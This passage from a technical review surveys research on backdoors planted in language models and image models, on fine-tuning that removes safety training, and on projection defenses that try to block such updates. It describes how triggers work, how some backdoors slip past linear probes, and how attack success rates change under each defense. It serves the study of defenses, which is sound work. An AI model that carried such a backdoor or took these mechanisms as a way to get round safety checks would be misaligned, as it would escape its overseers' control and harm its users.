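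There is some evidence that backdoors with the same payload might share an output direction whatever their triggers, simply because that direction produces the payload. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of one attention matrix in their Llama adapters and listed the 20 tokens it favored most. They recorded where payload words such as "HACKED" ranked in that list, assigning rank 21 if none appeared. The average rank was 21.0 for benign adapters, 20.4 with 1% poisoned data, 9.6 with 3% and 4.8 with 5%. There is no reason to expect a backdoor with a different payload to use the same direction.

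The result at 1% also gives reason to doubt the detector's perfect score. The detector still caught these adapters, although their strongest direction almost never pointed to the payload. Subtler spectral changes could explain this, but so could a difference in training data unrelated to the backdoor.

### Backdoor vectors in image models

The most direct comparisons of whole backdoor updates come from image models. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. They fine-tuned it on a classification task once with poisoned images and once without. The backdoor vector is the difference between the two results:

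BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

Because both models learned the same task, the subtraction removes much of what they learned from it. This makes the subtraction close to the benign control that most studies of shared subspaces lack.

Pawlak and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. BadNets uses a fixed patch that has no particular effect on the original model. BadMerging uses a patch optimized to cause errors in the original model, so it has some effect before any poisoned training. The table gives the average cosine between pairs of vectors for each dataset. It includes ordinary task vectors (the weight changes from clean fine-tuning on the same task) for comparison.

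| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| One of each kind | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

All of these cosines are far above chance for vectors with millions of entries. But backdoors with a fixed patch resembled one another less than ordinary fine-tunes did. Backdoors with optimized triggers were more alike, which Pawlak and colleagues attribute to the triggers exploiting the same weaknesses in the original model. If so, the shared directions reflect those weaknesses, and a backdoor that doesn't depend on them may not use the same directions.

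Some of the similarity could also come from subtracting the same clean model from both backdoored models. Suppose the three models differ only by random variation between training runs, with independent deviations of equal length: a and b for the backdoored models and c for the clean one. The backdoor vectors are then a − c and b − c. Their dot product is about the squared length of c, and each vector is about √2 times as long as c, so their cosine is about 0.5 even though the backdoors have nothing in common. A fair comparison needs a separate clean model for each vector.

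Measuring how one backdoor affects another is a stronger test of a shared subspace than the cosine similarity between their vectors. Adding one backdoor vector to a model often made another backdoor more effective. The effect was strong when the two backdoors differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. Sometimes the first backdoor strengthened the second but not the reverse.

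Pawlak and colleagues then tried to use the similarity for defense. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones and subtracted the vector of a simple white-square backdoor, without using knowledge of the real attack. On ImageNet100, the success rate of a BadMerging attack fell from 84.0% to 66.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.4 percentage points. On CIFAR100, the success rate fell from 27.3% to 20.7%. Subtraction barely helped against a stronger attack that combined several backdoor vectors, whose success rate on ImageNet100 fell from 99.99% to 99.83%. The backdoors therefore share a component, but removing it leaves most of the attacks' success rate intact.

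Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, got much better results, also with CLIP, by starting from the known trigger. They briefly fine-tuned the backdoored model on more triggered images, which strengthened the backdoor, and recorded the change in the weights. Subtracting a multiple of this change from the backdoored model's weights removed at least 97.9% of the attack's success in every test, while keeping about 96% of clean accuracy on average. This is good evidence of specificity for a single known backdoor.

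To test whether such a vector transfers across datasets, they also extracted one from a model backdoored on ImageNet-1K and subtracted it from models trained on CIFAR100 and SUN397. The CIFAR100 models had the same trigger and target label as the ImageNet-1K model, while the SUN397 models had the same trigger but a different target label.

| Attack | Success on CIFAR100, before → after | Success on SUN397, before → after | Clean accuracy on SUN397, before → after |
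|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 99.9% → 0.02% | 91.2% → 1.0% | 74.8% → 69.3% |
| Blended (faint noise) | 99.98% → 0.5% | 99.9% → 5.1% | 74.8% → 62.9% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.8% → 0.5% | 99.8% → 1.7% | 74.9% → 73.8% |

The vectors transfer well across datasets and reasonably well across target labels. But each row uses the same trigger, so the table doesn't show whether a vector for one trigger would remove a backdoor that uses a different trigger.

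Another experiment comes closer to testing that. Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, which searches a backdoored model for a patch that has a similar effect to the unknown trigger. Training the model on this stand-in patch and subtracting the resulting weight change reduced the real patch attack's success rate from 84.5% to 0.3%. The two patches look different, but they activate the same backdoor in the same model. A defender could therefore remove a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger, as long as the search found a patch that activated it. DECREE found no usable patch for BadCLIP, a more sophisticated attack.

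These results may not transfer to language models. An image backdoor of this kind only has to shift an image's classification toward one class, while a language model's backdoor may change the language, the tone or the model's course of action. Pawlak and colleagues leave language models to future work.

### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied several backdoors within the same language model, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families with up to eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. The payloads came in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positively or negatively, writing in uppercase or lowercase, and stating that the model's name is Bob or Alice.

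They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which ordinary writing follows the trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing any one of the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not weaken the backdoors, so the effect isn't ordinary forgetting.

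The Bob and Alice backdoors were the exception. Removing the other kinds left them nearly intact, and removing one of the two did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a backdoor triggered by a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than one triggered by a change of style or language.

A shared subspace is only one possible explanation for the spread. All the triggers had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested it by replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. This pair had shown weak transfer even with ordinary triggers, so the test is inconclusive. However, the common form can't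 fully explain the spread, because the Bob and Alice triggers had it too.

To explain when removing one backdoor also disables another, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations of each attention head and MLP. If removing either of two backdoors changed the activations in similar patterns, removing one usually disabled the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between the two patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the other backdoor's remaining success rate.

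This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. The changes were measured on prompts containing the trigger of the backdoor that might be affected. If that backdoor still works, the model is about to produce a different output from a model without the backdoor, so their activations will differ anyway. The measure also records how far each component's activations moved but not in which direction. Two removals could change the same head by the same amount in perpendicular directions and appear identical, like the two matrices at the start of this section.

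Bouger and colleagues propose that a defender could plant some backdoors and then remove them, hoping that this also removes unknown ones. That could work even if the backdoors share no weight subspace, since it only requires the removal training to generalize. But their experiment did not compare the updates that install the backdoors, so it doesn't show whether a projection defense could block them. A suitable test would train separate adapters with different triggers, some with the same payload and some with different ones, and compare the adapters' input and output directions separately.

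### A trigger that bypasses the language direction

If backdoors with similar payloads have to use the same internal representation, a defender could monitor or block that representation without knowing the triggers. Gaperon-8B, an English–French language model, is a counterexample to the simplest version of this idea. During pretraining, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes the model switch from English to French after three particular Latin words. There is no fine-tuning update to decompose, so the evidence comes entirely from activations.

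*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces the trigger's effect through the model's 32 layers. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger words into a signal at the last position in the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer converts it into a preference for French words. This MLP accounts for about 63% of the total effect.

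To follow the signal, they trained a simple classifier at each layer to distinguish ordinary French from English text. In the later middle layers, these classifiers labeled the triggered text as English, even though the model was about to write French. Yet disrupting the activations at the last position in any layer stopped the model from switching to French. This suggests that every layer carried the signal, but that the later middle layers represented it differently from ordinary French.

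Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, but the experiments support a slightly weaker claim. In the layers where the signal is best hidden, different pairs of French and English sentences give inconsistent directions, so the natural French direction is itself poorly defined. The classifiers clearly miss the signal, but it is less clear that there is a stable direction for it to be orthogonal to. The finding also covers only one trigger in one model.

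Triggered and ordinary inputs aren't processed separately through the whole network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention heads that matter most to the triggers with those that matter most to ordinary language choice in three sizes of Gaperon. Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same, far more than expected by chance. In the 8B model, the French and German triggers also shared at least five of their top ten heads.

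However, two triggers can use the same head and still require different directions to block, because a head can write many different vectors. For the head that ranked highest in both lists, the average output for the French trigger tended to resemble the head's output for ordinary French text, but outputs for French and German were much closer to perpendicular.

These results make it hard for a defender to choose where to intervene. In the middle layers, a filter built from ordinary French would miss the trigger. In the final layer, the trigger's signal has merged with the one for ordinary French, so blocking it would probably damage the model's ability to write French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suggests a possible solution, which is to use sparse autoencoders to look for features of the trigger itself. Many features in the attention and MLP outputs detected triggered prompts but didn't give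 useful control over the behavior. The features that controlled it best were in the residual stream, at the bottleneck through which the trigger's signal passes.

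## Do different kinds of implant share one subspace?

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that backdoors, persona shifts and safety removal all depend on the same few directions. If that were true, a defender could build a filter from known implants and expect it to stop new kinds. The best evidence for anything like this comes from activations, and it covers only backdoors.

### Five features from three backdoors

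In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors with very different payloads into separate copies of Qwen3-8B. Depending on the backdoor, the model would comply with harmful requests (a jailbreak), refuse harmless ones, withhold answers until it received a password, print a fixed threatening sentence, mislabel the sentiment of a text, or give harmful advice when the prompt named a particular country.

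To look for common structure, they used a sparse autoencoder for this model with about 65,000 features. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of tool to find persona features in GPT-4o. For the jailbreak, password and fixed-sentence backdoors, they ran 100 triggered prompts through the original and backdoored models, then listed the ten features whose average activation changed most for each backdoor. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

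On average, only about 3 × 10 × 10/65,000, or 0.005, features would appear on at least two of three random lists of ten, so the repetition isn't a coincidence. But the criterion is loose, because a feature needs to appear on only two lists and the ranking ignores whether its activation rose or fell. The prompts for the password and fixed-sentence backdoors also came from the same collection of math problems, which could favor math-related features.

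A larger problem is the lack of a benign control. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning on unrelated tasks reuses some of the same clusters of features, especially code-related ones. The five features might therefore respond to fine-tuning in general, or to any behavior that depends on a trigger, harmful or not.

### What the features control

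To test whether the features affect behavior, Mahmoud and colleagues steered the activations along each one. They suppressed the feature on prompts with the trigger to see whether the attack stopped, and amplified it on prompts without the trigger to see whether the backdoor behavior appeared. Each cell below gives the reduction in attack success after suppression, followed by the rate of the backdoor behavior after amplification, both in percent. The first three columns are the backdoors used to select the features.

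| Feature | Jailbreak | Fixed sentence | Password | Refusal | Country | Sentiment, LoRA | Sentiment, direct weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
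| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

Suppressing F33881 weakened all four backdoors that weren't used to select it. Suppressing F25828 stopped both a backdoor that makes the model comply and one that makes it refuse, so F25828 can't simply represent compliance.

But no feature works on every backdoor. F3459 almost completely controls the jailbreak but does not suppress the refusal or LoRA sentiment backdoors. The password backdoor also works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal behavior. Amplifying four of the features unlocked the model without the password, while suppressing them had no effect. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suggest that the features represent a switch between modes of behavior rather than harm.

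The two sentiment backdoors have the same goal, but one comes from LoRA training and the other from editing the weights directly. F33881 reduced the attack's success by 96% in the LoRA-trained model and 42% in the edited model, where the other features had little effect. The method of changing the weights therefore seems to affect how much the backdoor depends on these features.

Some of the effects may also come from disrupting the model. Amplifying any of the five features produced the attacker's sentiment label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts in the LoRA version. A direction built from questions such as "Are you a malicious model?" did so every time in both versions, although it has no obvious connection to sentiment. Strong enough steering might likewise stop a model from printing a fixed sentence. Steering random features with equal strength would help distinguish disruption from a shared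 mechanism, but the study has no such control.

None of the five features reliably reduced the effect of one further type of backdoor. Its training data paired prompts dated 2027 with content about Israel, and the model then favored Israel when answering unrelated questions with that date. The two features that did control this bias were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content, so this backdoor appears to be concentrated in features that it doesn't share with the other backdoors.

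### Blocking the features during training

The strongest evidence that different implants share a subspace comes from removing the five features from the activations during fine-tuning, using the method that Casademunt and colleagues developed. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the country backdoor's success rate from 89% to 2% and the sentiment backdoor's from 100% to 8.6%, although neither backdoor was used to select the features. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the fixed sentence's fell from 100% to zero.

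Results varied across models and payloads. In Gemma 3 4B, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32.3% to 29.2%. Refusal backdoors were also harder to prevent, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to overlap with the mechanisms behind legitimate refusals.

It is less clear whether the method would preserve useful learning. Average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within about two points of those from ordinary fine-tuning, so the models kept what they already knew, but the test didn't measure whether they could learn a new, harmless skill with the features removed. The experimenters also used a learning rate ten times lower for Gemma with the features removed. If the ordinary Gemma fine-tunes kept the higher rate, slower learning would explain part of the difference.

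Even a complete success would not identify which directions to block in the weights. For persona shifts, Nadaf found that removing a subspace from the activations prevented the harm, while removing the same subspace from the weight gradients had no effect.

### Does a weight direction transfer?

As a baseline for detecting triggered prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues took one direction from the singular value decomposition of the weight difference for one backdoor. They then tested whether it separated triggered from clean prompts in models with other backdoors. The table compares the direction's average AUC with that of a classifier trained on features from the jailbreak backdoor.

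| Model | Feature classifier | Weight direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.391 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.251 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.368 |

The weight direction scores much lower, but an AUC far below 0.5 is still informative because it means the detector usually ranked triggered prompts below clean ones. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and reversing it turns an AUC of 0.311 into 0.689. In Gemma 3 4B, all six backdoors scored below 0.5, including the jailbreak, so a defender could have used the jailbreak to choose the right sign for the other five.

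The feature classifier's average for Qwen3-8B also somewhat overstates its performance, because the average includes the jailbreak backdoor used for training and leaves out the directly edited one, on which the classifier scored 0.523. The average over the six backdoors not used for training is about 0.72. The triggered and clean prompts also differ by the trigger text itself, so either detector might be responding partly to unusual text. Running the same prompts through a model without a backdoor would test this.

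Directions from a model's own update work much better. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitored activations along the top 20 output directions of each attention-output and MLP-output update, and flagged values outside the normal range. Across nine setups with jailbreak backdoors, this caught 93% to 100% of triggered completions, with false alarms on less than 1% of benign inputs. The weaker transfer results suggest that an update's directions are more useful for detecting its own backdoor than for detecting others, although detection is also easier with many directions than with one.

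### Overlap with refusal

Refusal may also link different implants, since safety removal suppresses it and many backdoors switch it on or off. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared the backdoor direction, in which a trigger shifts the activations, with a four-dimensional refusal subspace. The cosines below measure how much of the backdoor direction lies in that subspace, and squaring them gives the fraction of its squared length that lies there.

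| Payload | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Insulting the user | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Inserting a secret key into code | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The overlap depends heavily on the payload. A backdoor that produces refusals naturally uses refusal directions, but only about 3% to 4% of the code backdoor's energy lies there. A filter aimed at refusal directions would probably miss most of that backdoor.

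The overlap also makes backdoors harder to remove safely when the defender needs to keep the shared directions. When Kim and colleagues edited Gemma's weights to remove the direction of one insult backdoor, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Protecting the refusal subspace and correcting later drift reduced this increase to about 6 points.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied five jailbreak backdoors, which remove a model's safety behavior when a trigger is present. In Llama 3.1 8B, all five adapters moved the refusal direction further from its original position than a clean math adapter did. Adding a correction based mainly on the original direction reduced the average attack success rate from 73.7% to 40.2%. We would expect jailbreaks to have some link to refusal, and strengthening refusal could help even if the backdoors work through other directions.

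In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied how far such links extend across behaviors, without training any models. They first removed two directions common to the decision to refuse, then built a two-dimensional activation subspace for each of five kinds of refused request, including copyright violations and deception. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.67 in Llama 3 8B, 0.33 in Mistral 7B and 0.27 in Gemma 2 9B, compared with about 0.0005 by chance.

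Removing the subspace for one kind of request changed the model's tendency to refuse the other kinds 91% to 96% as much as its tendency to refuse that kind. However, the subspaces in this test still contained the common decision directions, so large side effects were likely. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual content, but removing the subspace for sexual content affected refusals of deceptive requests much less. Similarly, a filter built from one implant might catch a second implant even if a filter built from the second would not catch the first.

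Sharma and colleagues report broadly similar patterns for jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But their main overlap scores compare kinds of refusal with one another, not refusal with sycophancy. Activation similarity can also be a poor guide to behavioral similarity. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes backdoored models in which activations for very different behaviors had a cosine similarity above 0.99, while activations for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have a cosine similarity near 0 or −1.

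### The closest comparisons of weights

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to comparing different implants in the weights. They estimated how much each weight helps a model produce harmful responses, then set the most important ones to zero unless they also mattered for harmless tasks. Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful responses, even when the model could not refuse. Weights identified from malware requests also mattered for producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

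Orgad and colleagues then used the same method on emergent misalignment. Removing selected weights before training on bad medical, financial or sports advice reduced the broad misalignment that followed, though the models still learned the narrow behavior. Removing weights found with one topic often worked for another. But removing the weights for harmful responses did not reduce emergent misalignment, and the researchers take this as a sign that the two are distinct problems.

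This failed transfer is some of the best evidence that different kinds of implant don't all share one mechanism, but it could have another explanation. In a separate test, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the ability to produce harmful responses. Training on bad advice might have restored it too, in which case the failed transfer would not show that the mechanisms are separate.

The experiment also tests which existing weights matter, not which directions an update uses. An update that changes only a few weights isn't necessarily low-rank. If 300 changed entries each occupy a different row and column of a matrix, the update has rank 300.

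In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.2 3B on reversed preferences about either harmlessness or helpfulness, using the same method and settings for both. The first principal component of the full updates separated the two groups perfectly. Models trained on reversed harmlessness preferences complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 15.3% for those trained on reversed helpfulness preferences and 11.2% for those with ordinary adapters.

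The two objectives produce different updates. But principal component analysis first subtracts the average update, which removes whatever all the adapters have in common, so the updates could share a large component and still separate perfectly. Paul's comparison also doesn't include a persona shift or a working backdoor.

Different implants may not even change the same matrices. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested Safe LoRA, a projection defense designed to preserve safety training, on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Safe LoRA did not reliably remove the backdoor. A defense that filters only the matrices LoRA usually changes cannot remove an update stored elsewhere.

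### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that compares the weight updates of a backdoor, a persona shift and a safety removal trained from the same base model. The related question for activations is whether different types of misalignment have the same low-dimensional geometry, and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes it as open.

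The comparison would need several adapters of each kind, along with matched benign adapters, because a high overlap among harmful updates would not show that the shared subspace is specific to harm. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites an earlier finding that LoRA updates from different harmful tasks share a subspace with angles near 20 degrees, an overlap of about 0.88. But *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that most angles between backdoor and benign updates were below 30 degrees in a model that processes images and text. Angles below 30 degrees correspond to overlaps above 0.75, so benign updates could share much of the similarity found among harmful ones.

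If different kinds of implant share a subspace, the updates that produce a backdoor and a persona shift should overlap clearly more with each other than either does with a benign update. A more useful test for a defender would be to build a subspace from two kinds of implant, block weight changes within it, and then try to train the third kind. Training a harmless task under the same restriction would show how much it limits useful learning.

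## How do projection and null-space defenses work, and how well?

Several research groups have built projection defenses without the results of that experiment. Nearly all aim to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's safety training, and researchers mainly test whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterward. Good results are therefore only weak evidence that the same defense would stop a backdoor or a persona shift.

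The defenses differ mainly in what they do to an update. Some keep it inside a subspace associated with alignment, while others push the model further along that subspace before or after fine-tuning. Others steer updates away from directions that matter to safety, or allow only updates that legitimate adapters could have produced.

### Staying inside the alignment subspace

Hsu and colleagues introduced one of the earliest projection defenses, Safe LoRA, in 2024. The provider fine-tunes with ordinary LoRA, then projects the weight update ΔW toward directions associated with alignment. These directions come from the alignment update V, which is the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. The simplest filter of this kind replaces ΔW with PΔW, where P projects onto the main output directions of V. It needs the weights of both models but no harmful examples.

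Projecting updates with P assumes that a model stays safe if fine-tuning changes it only along directions that alignment used. But a subspace has no sign, so P keeps −V, the update that would undo alignment completely, as fully as it keeps V. An alignment update also usually has a long tail of weak directions, so projecting onto all of them would remove almost nothing. The defender has to drop or shrink the weaker ones, and there is no obvious cutoff.

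AsFT (Yang et al., 2025) applies the same idea during training by penalizing (I − P)ΔW, the part of the update outside the alignment direction.

In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods alongside their own, GuardSpace. They fine-tuned three models on 900 grade-school math problems and 100 harmful examples, then gave them malicious prompts that were not in the training data. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that a classifier flagged as unsafe, followed by accuracy on math problems.

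| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 10.4 / 50.4 | 7.2 / 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 6.0 / 77.0 | 4.8 / 74.2 |

LoRA improved Qwen's math accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, but Safe LoRA kept only 1.4 of them. LoRA made Gemma worse at math, and Safe LoRA returned it almost to its original accuracy. In both cases the filter seems to have undone most of the fine-tuning, good and bad. Llama kept its improvement in math, but over a third of its answers to malicious prompts were still unsafe. This fits Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that alignment directions don't separate harmful updates from useful ones.

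AsFT did better, keeping 14.4 of Qwen's 17.4 points with far fewer unsafe answers. The penalty may help partly by making updates smaller in general. A penalty on a random subspace of the same size would test this, but the comparison doesn't include one. AsFT also became less effective as the proportion of harmful data increased. In Llama, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% with clean data to 20.8% when a fifth of the examples were harmful.

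### Pushing the model further along safety directions

The developer of an open model can't make anyone apply a filter, but it can change the weights before releasing them. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this by exaggerating the strongest part of the alignment update:

W_LoX = W_base + V + αP_kV

Here P_k projects onto the top k output directions of V, and α sets how much is added along them. With α = 1.25, the top k singular values of the alignment update become 2.25 times as large and the rest stay the same. The toy update from earlier had singular values 8, 2 and 1, so with k = 1 they would become 18, 2 and 1.

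To choose k, the researchers added only the strongest directions of V to the base model and looked for the smallest number that restored its refusals. A version of Llama 2 7B that they aligned with 65,600 preference examples needed six directions per matrix, and three other models needed three each.

This is some of the best evidence that safety training is concentrated in the weights, because it measures behavior rather than energy. In the model that needed six directions, even the top ten held only about 15% of the alignment update's energy. But the test was fairly easy to pass. It used 100 requests from AdvBench and counted a failure only when the judge gave the worst possible score. Sample refusals after the extra push include "No" and "None", and such simple responses may not need many directions.

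The next table shows how often the Llama model gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on five datasets. The last column shows a baseline that mixes examples of safe behavior into the fine-tuning data.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary aligned model | With LoX | With safe examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
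| 10 examples of an "obedient" identity | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX helped with every dataset and reduced math accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Adding safe examples worked at least as well on four of the five datasets, but the developer of an open model can't make users add them.

The results are less consistent elsewhere. The 42.3% figure averages three runs with rates of 12%, 38% and 77%. In a Llama model aligned with less data, LoX raised the rate of harmful answers after training on the identity dataset from 69.3% to 81.3%. In Mistral 7B, it barely helped after training on Alpaca. In longer training on math at the highest learning rate, LoX made no difference after one or six passes through the data and made the model less safe after two.

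Perin and colleagues mapped how refusals change as the weights move, and found that LoX shifts the model away from the boundary where it starts to comply. This suggests that LoX works by giving the model a larger safety margin. For example, if a model started with a strength of 8 along some direction and stopped refusing at 3, an update of −5 would be enough to reach that point. Raising the starting value to 18 would mean an update of −15, which takes more training but is still possible. Even before any fine-tuning, LoX lowered the model's average helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 on a five-point scale.

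*LoX* also argues, less convincingly, that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace, because a smaller fraction of the total weight change lay in that subspace after fine-tuning. But this fraction would fall even if fine-tuning left the safety component unchanged. Suppose the total weight change has length 10 and its component in the safety subspace has length 4, a ratio of 0.4. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular update of length 10 that lies entirely outside the subspace, the total length rises to 14.1 and the ratio falls to 0.28, although the safety component still has length 4.

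### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues add safety directions after the damage instead. To find a safety update, they fine-tuned an aligned model on 500 harmful questions and answers and reversed the resulting weight change. Calling the reversed change δ, the repair is

W_repaired = W_tuned + αPδ,

where P projects onto the subspace they had found from the aligned model's activations on 128 harmful requests with refusals. In the full method, P also gives more weight to the stronger directions.

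Llama 3.1 8B refused 4% of AdvBench requests after being fine-tuned to sort questions by topic on data that included some harmful examples. The repair raised this to 100%, while sorting accuracy went from 63% to 64%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds a safety update without this projection, reached only 33% refusals and reduced accuracy to 25%. The projection therefore seems to remove much of what makes a raw safety update reduce accuracy.

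However, the defender had nearly ideal information, because the harmful examples used to compute δ came from the same collection as those in the contaminated training data. The repair was therefore close to subtracting a known kind of damage. It is less clear whether it would work as well against a different kind.

The theoretical argument for the shared subspace also has a gap. Its proof relies on the assumption that the part of δ that harms general abilities won't appear among the main directions of the activations, because it doesn't affect safety. But the method ranks directions by energy, and a direction can have a lot of energy without affecting safety. The subspace is also larger than "low-rank" suggests. At a setting the researchers used in some of their tests, the shares of directions they kept for two attention matrices in the same layer differed by more than 30 percentage points,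 so at least one matrix kept over 30% of its directions.

Researchers have also used projection in reverse, to protect a model's general abilities from safety training. OGPSA (2026) projects the safety updates away from directions those abilities depend on.

### Steering training away from safety

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can try to prevent the damage by choosing where training takes place. Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, look for output directions that matter to the customer's task but not to safety. For each layer they compute

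M = (1 − β)C₊ − βC₋,

where C₊ is the average of hhᵀ over the layer's outputs h on the customer's data, and C₋ is the same average on harmful questions with refusals. The adapter starts in the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors of M. The method needs about 256 examples of each kind.

For example, suppose three output directions have energies of 10, 6 and 4 on the customer's data, and 9, 1 and 0 on the safety data. With β = 0, the safety data has no influence and the first direction ranks highest. With β = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 2.5 and 2, so the second ranks highest. With β = 0.9, they are −7.1, −0.3 and 0.4, so the third ranks highest. Raising β helps avoid directions that are active during refusals, but gives up some of the energy useful for the task.

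The subspace only determines where training starts. Both LoRA matrices remain trainable, so the adapter can move out of the subspace, and the method does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

In a test on Llama 2 7B, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the model to summarize conversations and then asked it 330 malicious questions. Four answers received the worst harmfulness score before fine-tuning, eight after ordinary LoRA and none after SC-LoRA with β = 0.9. SC-LoRA's summaries also scored slightly higher. The differences are small, and each result comes from a single run. A harder test used 25,600 math examples and replaced 1% of them with harmful ones. With β = 0.9, they report almost no loss of safety and math accuracy 3.8 percentage points higher than with full fine-tuning.

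Another approach is to freeze the parts of the weights that matter to safety. Wei and colleagues found that freezing individual weights doesn't work very well. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, suggest that the problem is the choice of coordinates, since information about safety may be spread over many weights even if it is concentrated in a few combinations of them.

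Their method, WSR-Tune, therefore rewrites each matrix W as W̃ = WU, where the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals. It then freezes the entries of W̃ that refusals are most sensitive to and trains the rest. The table gives a harmfulness score for Llama 2 7B, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

| What the defender freezes | Harmfulness after fine-tuning |
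|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8 |
| 10% of the original weights | 34.0 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.4 |
| 50% of the original weights | 18.4 |
| 10% of the rewritten weights | 14.7 |

Freezing a tenth of the rewritten weights protected the model better than freezing half of the original weights. This is good evidence that directions are a better target than individual weights, although it doesn't show that the frozen directions are useless for other tasks.

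Defenses such as SC-LoRA and WSR-Tune can take the opposite approach to Safe LoRA and AsFT. If both groups used the same alignment subspace, one would keep PΔW and the other would keep (I − P)ΔW, the part the first removes. They use different subspaces, however. Safe LoRA and AsFT start from a difference in weights, while SC-LoRA and WSR-Tune start from activations on harmful prompts, so both approaches could be right about their own subspace. But both could also reduce harm just by weakening the update, as the filters did in the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues.

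### The null-space guarantee

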